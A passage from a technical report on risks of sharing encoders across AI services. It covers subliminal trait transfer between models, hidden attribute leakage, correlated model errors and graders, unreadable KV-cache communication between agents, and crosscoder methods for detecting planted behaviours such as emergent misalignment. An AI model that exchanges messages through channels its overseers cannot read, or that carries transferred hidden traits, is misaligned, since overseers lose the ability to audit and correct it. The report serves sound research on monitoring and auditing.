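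Newer results complicate this account, and they conflict with each other. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), whose title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* gives their conclusion, worked mainly with the chat models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. Transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student whose teacher loved wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt.

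*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports transfer without low-rank adapters, and between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. It used base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and this may explain some of the disagreement. For now, a common starting model seems to make transfer easier to explain and perhaps more likely, but it does not look like a requirement that a company could rely on to prevent transfer.

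Filtering outputs is a weak defence here, since Cloud and colleagues saw the effect even after filtering theirs down to bare numbers. Nief and colleagues cite a more targeted approach by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect vanished when they excluded from training the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. This approach requires access to both models and removes the tokens from which the student has most to learn. If the company trains its corrector on the translator's output, using an unrelated base model for the corrector would be sensible but would not rule out the effect.

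### Information a service receives but does not need

Even without retraining, a shared encoder loosens the limits on information that Drexler relies on, because the abuse classifier receives vectors that also have to support translation. Giving the classifier its own encoder would not fully restore those limits. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained networks on single tasks and found that their final hidden layers revealed properties unrelated to those tasks. One network learned to estimate the age of a tweet's author. A second model used that network's vectors to identify which of 151 people had written each tweet, and was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for always guessing the most frequent author.

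They then tried censoring, which trains the encoder to hide the property while it learns its task. The table shows results for one method, in which the encoder trains against a second model trained to recover the property.

| Task of the network | Hidden property | Guessing | Recovered from the vectors | Recovered after censoring | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2%, 58.0% |
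| Score of a review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 57.8%, 56.8% |
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4%, 90.2% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4%, 90.8% |

For tweets, censoring lowered accuracy by 18 points and hid very little. For scenes, it removed most of the leak with almost no loss of accuracy, and a different method cut recovery to 2.3%. Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks, and the tweet results support that. The scene results suggest that censoring is worth trying, although a determined opponent could undo part of the protection. Censoring also requires someone to name the property in advance and supply examples. Training networks on faces of only one race left race about as easy to recover from their vectors as before.

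These findings are compatible with those of Johnston and Fusi, whose networks discarded most of the information they did not need when they had only one or two tasks. A network can discard most of the information about a property and still keep enough to identify someone far more often than by chance. Real text also contains many clues to its author, some of which probably help with the task.

The vectors from the company's encoder reveal much more than a single property. The translator's head turns them into complete sentences, so anyone with both the vectors and that head can read the message in another language. Keeping the head and the encoder secret might not be enough to keep the message private. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jha and colleagues showing that embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, can be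 translated from one model's code into another's. Someone who obtained the company's vectors might therefore be able to convert them into a code they already know how to read.

Freezing the encoder doesn't help with this problem, and neither do adapters that still pass on an information-rich vector. Sending each service less information would be better. If the abuse classifier has a linear head, the company can compute the score next to the encoder and send the classifier's operators one number per message. The translator needs more than one number, so its vectors need the same protection as the messages. Whoever runs the encoder would still have access to all the messages and their vectors.

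### Errors that recur across services

If the encoder represents regional slang badly, a threat written in it might cause all three services to fail. The classifier can miss the threat, the corrector can replace the crucial word, and the translator can turn the message into something harmless. Suppose the classifier and a backup filter each miss 5% of threats. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of threats get past both, but if they miss the same messages, 5% do and the backup doesn't help.

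Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, against a chance level of about 13%. In that second set, sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 7. One pair in the first set, a Meta language model and a text-and-image model from the same family, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

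These comparisons give several models the same questions, which is the right test for a classifier and its backup. Services that do different jobs are a harder case. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether sharing components causes the same people to get bad outcomes from every system. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model across tasks gave mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that error rates on several text classification datasets followed similar trends as the underlying model varied. That suggests a weak base model does poorly on many tasks, but it doesn't show that the errors occur on the same messages.

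Per-service adapters may or may not make the services' errors more independent, and the company would have to measure this on messages that all its services process. Freezing the encoder preserves its flaws. Filtering outputs helps only if the filter can detect what the services missed, and a filter built on the same encoder often can't.

Buying a second model from another developer helps less than it should, because models from different developers tend to make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone, or because answers to a few had leaked into the training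 data.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates the practical effect. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of people would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the gap is an upper limit on the harm from shared errors.

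An automated check can also miss errors that it shares with the model it is checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The company should therefore choose a backup or grader by how many of the first model's known failures it catches. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, and Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one model in a combination can make the whole less accurate if that model's remaining errors become more like those of the others.

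## What is passed when models exchange hidden states instead of text?

When models exchange hidden states, the sender usually sends its KV cache, the vectors that a transformer stores for all the text it has already processed. The receiver can then build on the sender's processing without either model writing a message. Researchers call this latent communication. It is the closest existing case to services joined by a learned interface, and it removes the readable channels that Shah's safety case relied on. Experiments show that a receiver can extract private facts from the cache almost perfectly, and that when a cache raises a benchmark score, a cache from a different question can raise it just as much.

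For every token, each attention layer of a transformer computes a key and a value from the token's hidden state. To process a later token, the layer computes a query $q$ and returns

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of the tokens so far, and $d$ is the length of a key. The result is an average of the values, weighted towards the tokens whose keys best match the query. A model that receives another model's keys and values can therefore attend to text it never read.

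Suppose the company runs its corrector and its translator as two copies of one language model with different prompts. The corrector could pass the translator either the repaired message as text or its own cache.

### Two copies of one model

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system that passes the cache between agents, which are copies of one model prompted for different roles. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence.

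In LatentMAS, the planner reads the question and its prompt as usual. It then takes the last layer's hidden state directly as its next input, whereas a model would normally use that state to choose a word and take the word as input. Last-layer states have different statistics from the word embeddings that the first layer normally receives, so LatentMAS first multiplies them by a matrix calculated from the model's input and output embeddings. The planner repeats this step up to 80 times, producing a series of vectors that Zou and colleagues call latent thoughts. LatentMAS then copies the planner's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the critic's own. The critic and the refiner work in the same way. Only the solver writes text, and no part of the process requires training.

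Zou and colleagues report that the sequential version improved accuracy by an average of 14.6% over a single model across nine benchmarks. It improved accuracy by only 2.8% over the same four roles exchanging text, so most of the 14.6% gain seems to come from using several agents. On individual tasks, the difference from the text version ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.4. LatentMAS also ran about four times as fast and produced 70.8% fewer output tokens.

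The usual argument for expecting better accuracy is that vectors can hold more information than words. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 such methods, Liu (2026) estimates that one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Zou and colleagues also prove that a receiver given the cache produces the same outputs as one given the sender's outputs directly. Neither the estimate nor the proof shows how much of the sender's work the receiver uses.

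The drawback is that the planner, critic and refiner leave no transcript a person could read. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts latent thoughts into text, but the receiving model never gets that text. A developer who reads it is relying on a translation and would need separate evidence that the translation is faithful. A later section discusses this problem.

### Two different models

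LatentMAS needs agents that share a model, because one model's cache is of little use to another. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connect different models by training a small network, the fuser, to convert between their caches. They call the sending model the Sharer and the other the Receiver.

Both models read the same input. If their tokenizers split the text differently, the system matches each of the Receiver's tokens to the Sharer's token that covers most of the same characters. It pairs the two models' last layers, then the layers before those, and so on backwards. For each layer $n$ of the Receiver, the fuser $F_n$ combines the Receiver's cache $C_n$ with the cache $C^S_{m(n)}$ from the paired layer of the Sharer, and adds the result to the Receiver's own cache:

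$$C_n' = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\ C^S_{m(n)}\big).$$

For each layer, a learned gate determines whether to add anything. Fu and colleagues keep both models frozen and train only the fuser, so that the Receiver predicts the correct response. Nobody specifies what information the fuser should pass on, which makes it the kind of interface Ngo expected developers to prefer.

With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the Receiver and three different Sharers, fusing the caches raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 10 to 12 points over the Receiver alone. Accuracy was also 3 to 5 points higher than when the Sharer wrote the Receiver a text analysis of the question. In one timing test, fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds, while writing the analysis took 1.3 seconds.

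Fu and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. The table gives the averages over the four benchmarks.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver after fine-tuning, with no Sharer | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a copy of itself as the Sharer | 46.4% |
| Receiver with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the Sharer | 48.0% |

Connecting the Receiver to a copy of itself that was given the same question produced about three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning, even though the copy had no new knowledge to add. Using a different model instead of the copy added only 1.5 points more. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from extra training and processing, and only a small part could have come from the other model's knowledge.

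### Giving the receiver the wrong cache

A more direct way to find out whether the receiver uses the content of a cache is to swap it for another. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, did this with LatentMAS as its developers released it. They kept the receiver and its prompt fixed, and replaced the cache with one of the following:

- the cache that the sender produced for a different question in the same batch;
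- a cache of the same size filled with zeros;
- random noise with the same mean and variance as the real cache in each layer.

The first replacement is the most informative because it changes only which question each cache is paired with. Across the batch, the receiver still gets the same set of well-formed caches, so any loss of accuracy must come from the mismatch.

Cheng and colleagues first created a task that the receiver could not do alone. The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given signal word. They generated new strings for the task, so the receiver could not have learned them in training. They also tried a cache from a sender that had read four irrelevant facts in the same format.

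Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly with the true cache in each of three runs. With irrelevant facts, it scored between 23% and 25%, about chance for four options. With another question's cache, it scored below chance because about 64% of its answers were correct for the other question's facts. The receiver was evidently using the cache even when this produced wrong answers. Four other models showed the same pattern. The weakest, Mistral-Nemo-12B, scored about 85% with the true cache, although it was almost always right when given the facts as text.

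The next experiments used standard benchmarks, where the receiver gets the whole question directly. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including a condition with no cache from the sender.

| Cache from the sender | Private facts | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
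| For the same question | 100% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| For another question | 11.1% | 93.7% | 97.0% | 74.8% |
| Irrelevant facts | 24.3% | – | – | – |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 93.0% | 96.2% | 60.5% |
| Matched noise | – | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| None | – | 93.0% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

On all three benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with a cache from a different question as with the right one. Matching answers do not explain this, since the two questions had the same answer in only 7 of 500 cases on GSM8K. Nor was the receiver ignoring the cache altogether, because its performance collapsed under noise.

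A test can fail to find a difference because it is too weak. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a difference larger than a set margin. They chose a margin of 2.8 points, the average improvement over text that Zou and colleagues claim. They could rule out a larger difference for three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and for the 8B model on MedQA. In one of these seven cases, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the matching cache still had a detectable advantage of 1.5 points. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no advantage but could not rule out a difference larger than the margin.

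The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from sets intended for training, so the models may have memorised some answers and needed the cache less. When the team repeated the GSM8K test with Qwen3-8B on official test questions, the score was 0.6 points higher with the wrong cache than with the right one.

### Why a higher score is not evidence of transmission

On MedQA, adding the sender's cache raised accuracy from 64.2% to 75.2%, but a cache built from a different medical question raised it almost as much, to 74.8%. A developer who saw only the first result could easily mistake the 11-point gain for medical reasoning passed from one agent to the other.

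Zeroing the cache is also a poor test of content. It cost 14.7 points on MedQA, which Cheng and colleagues divide into three parts:

$$\underbrace{75.2-74.8}_{0.4}\;+\;\underbrace{74.8-64.2}_{10.6}\;+\;\underbrace{64.2-60.5}_{3.7}\;=\;14.7.$$

Only 0.4 points depend on having the right cache. Having any well-formed cache accounts for 10.6 points, and the other 3.7 arise because the zeros themselves hurt performance, since the receiver does better with no cache at all. Part of the 10.6 points came from formatting. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read 554 of 2,500 answers, compared with 34 when the receiver had the right cache.

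A cache can also make the receiver worse. Qwen3-4B scored 95.6% on ARC-Challenge alone and 88.3% with the correct cache.

The sender had no information that the receiver could not work out from the question, so these results do not show that the caches were empty. When Cheng and colleagues put the invented facts in the receiver's own prompt, the receiver scored 100% whichever question's cache it was given. This is weak evidence, because no cache could have improved a perfect score, but it is consistent with the idea that the right cache matters when the receiver lacks information.

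Another audit suggests that harder problems may be an exception. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, also replaced LatentMAS messages with messages for other questions. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues did not test, communication raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. Of those points, 8.3 remained after the messages were replaced, so the other 6.7 depended on having the right message.

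The audits differ more directly on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu found that communication changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by −1 point, which combined a loss of 6.2 points from receiving any message with a gain of 5.2 from receiving the right one. Cheng and colleagues put that gain at 1.5 points. Their estimate is probably more reliable because they used 500 questions and five runs, while Zhang and Emu used 100 questions. With Qwen3-8B, Zhang and Emu's estimates of both effects changed sign. In both audits, the overall score alone would not have shown what the message contributed.

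Even when models are shown to pass content to each other, that content may not come from the sender's latent thoughts. The LatentMAS cache includes keys and values for the text the sender read as well as for its latent thoughts. When Cheng and colleagues used a version that passes on only the newest latent thoughts, accuracy on the private facts fell from 100% to about 3.5%. The receiver may therefore have been using the sender's stored text. But the scoring program couldn't read most of the answers this version produced, so the experiment is inconclusive.

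### The same test on other systems

Even when a task requires information from the Sharer, the cache may fail to convey it. Cheng and colleagues gave the private-facts test to the released version of Cache-to-Cache, with Qwen2.5-7B as the Sharer and Qwen3-8B as the Receiver. The Receiver scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with the wrong one, so the fused cache was not conveying the facts. It was still affecting the answers, because the score fell to 6% when zeros replaced the cache.

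This does not show that the gains Fu and colleagues reported were spurious. Their main results used a much smaller Receiver, and both models read the same input. Training on shared input does little to teach a fuser to pass on facts that only the Sharer has seen, which may explain the result.

A third system, KVComm, passes the caches from only some of the sender's layers. When it passed caches from 11 of 36 layers, the receiver scored 31.6% with the right cache and 22.6% with the wrong one. Some private content got through, but far less than with the full cache.

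Passing caches between services can expose confidential text. In the LatentMAS result, Qwen3-8B could use random strings it had never seen after receiving a full cache from a copy of itself. If the company's corrector passed its cache to the translator, the translator would receive everything the corrector had read, including any confidential instructions in its prompt. A written message can leave those instructions out, and someone can check that it does. Fu and colleagues suggest that exchanging caches could improve privacy because the models send no explicit text, but a cache needs the same protection as the original text, as do the shared encoder's vectors.

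### Is a latent channel better than text?

The speed advantage is much clearer than any advantage in accuracy. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, tested latent communication on questions about short passages. One copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B read the whole passage. The receiver, another copy, read it with the answer blanked out and was right 18% of the time. When the receiver could also attend to the first copy's cache, it scored 55.5%, and a small trained adapter raised this to 69.5%. When the receiver read the full passage as text, it scored 66.5%. With 200 questions and a single run, the difference between the adapter and the full text is not statistically significant.

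The text in this comparison was the original passage. A summary written by the first copy might have left out the answer, so we can't infer from this result how a cache compares with the messages that agents normally exchange. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which a latent channel matched text but never exceeded it. Zou and colleagues and Fu and colleagues report higher accuracy with hidden states than with text, but the audits make it harder to attribute that difference to richer messages.

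Latent channels are also fragile. When Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar keys the same model had produced for other text, accuracy fell to zero. Adding the other copy's cache alongside the receiver's own avoided this problem, but only between closely matched models. When the cache came from GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is from a different model family, no version scored above 8%.

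Even small differences between caches mattered. An adapter trained on the receiver's own caches still worked with a sender whose caches had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's (1 means they point in the same direction). At 0.9933, it did no better than its control. Fine-tuning the company's corrector could therefore break its connection to the translator, even if nobody changed the connection itself. Messages in English would be more likely to keep working after the update.

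Liu recommends latent communication for closely linked models that share a representation, when speed is important and no user needs to see the intermediate messages. Text is better when people have to oversee the exchange or when the models belong to different organisations. Since the two methods tied on score, a company that chose latent communication would be giving up a readable record mostly to save time and computation.

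Text is also an incomplete record. Deng and colleagues describe it as a lossy projection of the model's internal state, so a message can omit reasoning that influenced the sender's answer. An auditor who reads the message still knows exactly what the receiver was told, provided that text is the only channel between the two models.

### Structured messages

Some researchers have tried to give latent messages more structure than a raw cache has. In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025), Zheng and colleagues assume that underlying factors, which they call thoughts, generate the agents' hidden states. They prove that, under certain conditions, one can recover which factors two agents share and which affect only one of them. Their system extracts the factors from the agents' states and gives each agent the ones relevant to it.

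Such a separation could show the company what the corrector and translator have in common and let it withhold the rest. But as with the disentanglement theorems discussed earlier, recovering a factor does not explain what it means, and the conditions of the proof may not hold in a large language model. According to Zhang and Emu, the evaluation of the system also lacked a test that separates the effect of question-specific content from the general effect of receiving a message.

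In *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), Drexler instead proposed quasilinguistic neural representations, which would keep some of the structure of language but replace words with vectors and sentences with graphs that link those vectors. The message "Ana threatened Ben" might have one vector for each person and one for the threat, with links showing who threatened whom. A reader could follow the links without having to find them inside a single large vector.

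The vectors would still need interpreting, and joint training could change their meanings, as it changed the meaning of English words in the translation experiments. The links could also drift from their original roles if nothing constrained them. Drexler's report sets out a direction for research, so it doesn't show whether models trained to communicate this way would keep the structure readable.

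## Can sparse features show what services share and what has changed?

Sparse features can give the company a useful list of what its services seem to share and what an update may have changed, but the list will be incomplete and will partly reflect the method used. A sparse autoencoder breaks each hidden state into a few features from a dictionary, and an analyst can then work out which features each head uses. A crosscoder extends this to two versions of a model by learning one dictionary for both. Either method can miss a feature or split it across several entries, and a crosscoder can also make a feature look new when the old version already had it.

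### A table of features by service

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state $h$ as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature for the current input, which is never negative. An encoder calculates the strengths from $h$. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and $b$ to minimise

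$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The features aren't specified in advance, so after training a person or a language model labels each one from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

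If a service has a linear head with weights $w_t$, its output splits into one contribution per feature:

$$w_t\cdot h = w_t\cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w_t\cdot d_i) + w_t\cdot e,$$

where $e = h - \hat h$ is whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Suppose that $b$ and $e$ are zero, and a message activates two features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and strengths 2 and 1. The hidden state is then (2.6, 0.8). If the abuse classifier's head has weights (1, 0) and a spam filter's head has weights (0, 1), the contributions are as follows.

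| Feature | Strength | Contribution to the classifier | Contribution to the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The second feature reaches both services, while the first reaches only the classifier. The company could remove the second feature by subtracting its contribution, (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2, 0). The ablation formula given earlier would instead leave (1.28, −0.96), because it also removes the part of the first feature that lies along $d_2$.

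The translator's head isn't linear, so the company would have to remove features one at a time, measure how the translations change, and average the results over many messages, since a feature contributes nothing when it is inactive. Even then, the table shows how much each feature influences a service, but not whether that influence helps. The 0.6 that the classifier receives from the second feature may improve its predictions, or it may be interference that slightly worsens them.

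Labels are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test from Anthropic's circuits update of May 2026, in which a language model was given groups of three to five similar features and had to pick the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the inputs that activated each feature. Also showing it the features' effects on output words and their connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The survey also covers an experiment that scored how well labels predict when features activate. A dictionary of frozen random directions scored 0.87, and a trained one scored 0.90.

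The experiment closest to editing a single service is SHIFT, by Marks and colleagues, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes. They trained a linear head to identify people's professions from text, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then found the features that influenced the head, and a person removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In the small language model Pythia-70M, this meant removing 55 of 67 features. The head's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining the head raised it to 89.0%. Removing the same number of random features had no effect.

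In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the edit raised worst-group accuracy only from 18.2% to 50.0% without retraining. The person making the edit also knew which false cue to look for, and the researchers did not compare the edit with simply removing a direction fitted to predict gender. Still, the company could try a similar edit on its abuse classifier. To protect the other services, it would have to apply the edit only when computing the classifier's copy of the hidden state.

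### One dictionary for two versions

The company could also use features to check an update, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But a dictionary trained on one version may have no entry for a feature that only the other version uses. A crosscoder avoids this by training on both versions together. For each input $x$, it computes one set of strengths and gives each feature two directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{old}}(x) = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{old}},\qquad
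\hat h^{\text{new}}(x) = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{new}}.$$

If only the new version uses a feature, the old direction should shrink to nearly zero, because it does not help to reconstruct the old hidden state. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

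$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A feature counts as specific to the new version if its value is from 0.9 to 1, specific to the old version if it is from 0 to 0.1, and shared by both if it is from 0.4 to 0.6. For example, a feature with a length of 1 in the new version and 0.05 in the old has a value of 0.975.

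This measure ignores changes in direction. Suppose an update moves the second feature in the example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). Its length is still 1, so $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. But its contribution to the classifier has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, and its contribution to the spam filter has fallen by the same amount. If the heads stay fixed, the company should therefore also calculate

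$$f_j\; w_t\cdot\big(d_j^{\text{new}}-d_j^{\text{old}}\big)$$

for each service $t$. That gives a second table, which shows how a change in each feature affects each service.

### False "new" features

Early crosscoders found many features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues showed that the training penalty had created many of them. The penalty for each feature was

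$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert\big),$$

which can shrink a weak direction all the way to zero. Take a single feature that has a true length of 1 in the new version and 0.4 in the old, and let its strength be 1 whenever it is active. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the crosscoder chooses each length $x$ to minimise $(a-x)^2+x$, where $a$ is the true length. The best choice is $a - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The new direction gets a length of 0.5 and the old one disappears, so the feature looks completely new even though the old version had it at 40% of the strength.

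The other problem is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is $2f$ for a shared feature of strength $f$, and also $2f$ for two features of strength $f$, one used only for the old version and the other only for the new. The crosscoder can therefore represent a single shared concept as one lost feature and one gained feature.

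To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new feature's direction was present in the old model's hidden states. In their crosscoder experiments on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method had classified as chat-only failed this test. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of inputs. This discourages splitting a shared feature into a separate one for each model, because the pair takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the test, including features for requests that the model should refuse and for false statements by the user.

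They also tested whether the features accounted for differences in behaviour. They added features to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. For the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the features that looked most specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

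Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that training caused to activate on different inputs, because both versions share the strengths $f_j$. If the company's update made a feature for swearing activate on polite threats, the crosscoder might list it as a new feature for threats.

### Changes that a crosscoder misses

A limit on the number of active features creates the opposite bias. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both versions but counts only once towards the limit, so training usually favours it over a feature that helps with one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes one remedy that designates some features as shared and penalises them only 10–20% as much as the others. The shared features can then represent what the models have in common, leaving the rest free to represent differences.

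Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. A feature in one model's part cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations. In artificial data with known concepts, the method found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also produced more false positives. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the method found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature.

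The design forces these features to be exclusive, so their place in the dictionary is not evidence that the other model lacks them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested them separately. They fitted a linear map between the two models' hidden states, used it to translate each feature, and checked whether the feature had a similar effect in the other model. The features from the reserved parts were less likely to transfer than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder.

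The effects of narrow fine-tuning are harder still to detect, because it may change hidden states only slightly. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train the dictionary to reconstruct both versions' hidden states and the difference between them. They reserve 20% of the features for shared content, and only the other 80% can help reconstruct the difference. To make the difference easier to detect, they include text that each version wrote in response to ordinary prompts.

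They tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for instance by teaching them false facts or inducing emergent misalignment. For all ten, it found at least one feature that matched the altered behaviour and could increase or reduce it. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a sparsity setting of 400 succeeded on four. The result was weakest for a model that had acquired a love of cats by training on numbers. Strengthening the feature in the original model made that model talk more about animals in general, and the effects on unrelated prompts were inconsistent.

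Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to test whether the method produces false differences. All the features that were free to differ had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. The result is reassuring, but the test was not difficult, because the company would always compare versions that differ somewhere. It would need to know how often harmless updates produce features that look alarming.

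For the models with false facts or emergent misalignment, adding the recovered direction to the original model also produced the altered behaviour. As with the toxic persona feature, training may have strengthened something the original model could already do, so a search for entirely new features could miss an update's most important effect.

### When one feature becomes several

The table by service assumes that each row corresponds to one property, but the sparsity penalty can be lower when a feature combines properties. Suppose "threat" has the direction (1, 0), and bomb threats also activate a second feature with the direction (0, 1), so their hidden state is (1, 1). An autoencoder with those two directions needs both features for every bomb threat, for a penalty of 2. If it instead used (1, 1) as a single direction for bomb threats and left the "threat" feature inactive, it would reconstruct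 the hidden state just as well with a penalty of 1, or about 1.41 if the penalty accounted for the direction's length.

Researchers call this absorption. The feature labelled "threat" would still activate on every other kind of threat, so its label would look right. But if the company removed that feature from the vectors it sends to the translator, bomb threats would get through unchanged.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an example from Chanin and colleagues' work on Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". A feature specific to that word activated instead, and removing it sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Average rates of this absorption reached about 35% and rose with larger, sparser dictionaries. The rates come from one spelling task and depend on hand-set thresholds, so they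 may not apply to threats.

A large dictionary can also split a feature without finding anything new. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries still scored better on the training objective than the best two-entry dictionary. In GPT-2 small, a property with only two possible values was spread over at least ten features, each active on a different small set of prompts with no obvious meaning.

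Making the dictionary smaller creates another problem, called hedging. An autoencoder with too few entries can reduce its error by merging properties that often occur together, such as threats and swearing. The company would then see a single row that appears to serve both the abuse classifier and the corrector, even if the classifier used only the threats and the corrector only the swear words.

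No dictionary size has proved to be the right one. Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and reduced its error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also summarises these experiments). But when they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, the second autoencoder's 2,304 entries explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many of the original entries could therefore be combinations of simpler ones.

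The random starting point of training also affects which features appear. In one test by the same team, 94% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different starting point. Other work, cited in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), found that repeated training often produced substantially different sets of features. The company could train several dictionaries and give more weight to features that recur. It would still have to check for absorption, because training encourages it in every run.

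### What the dictionary leaves out

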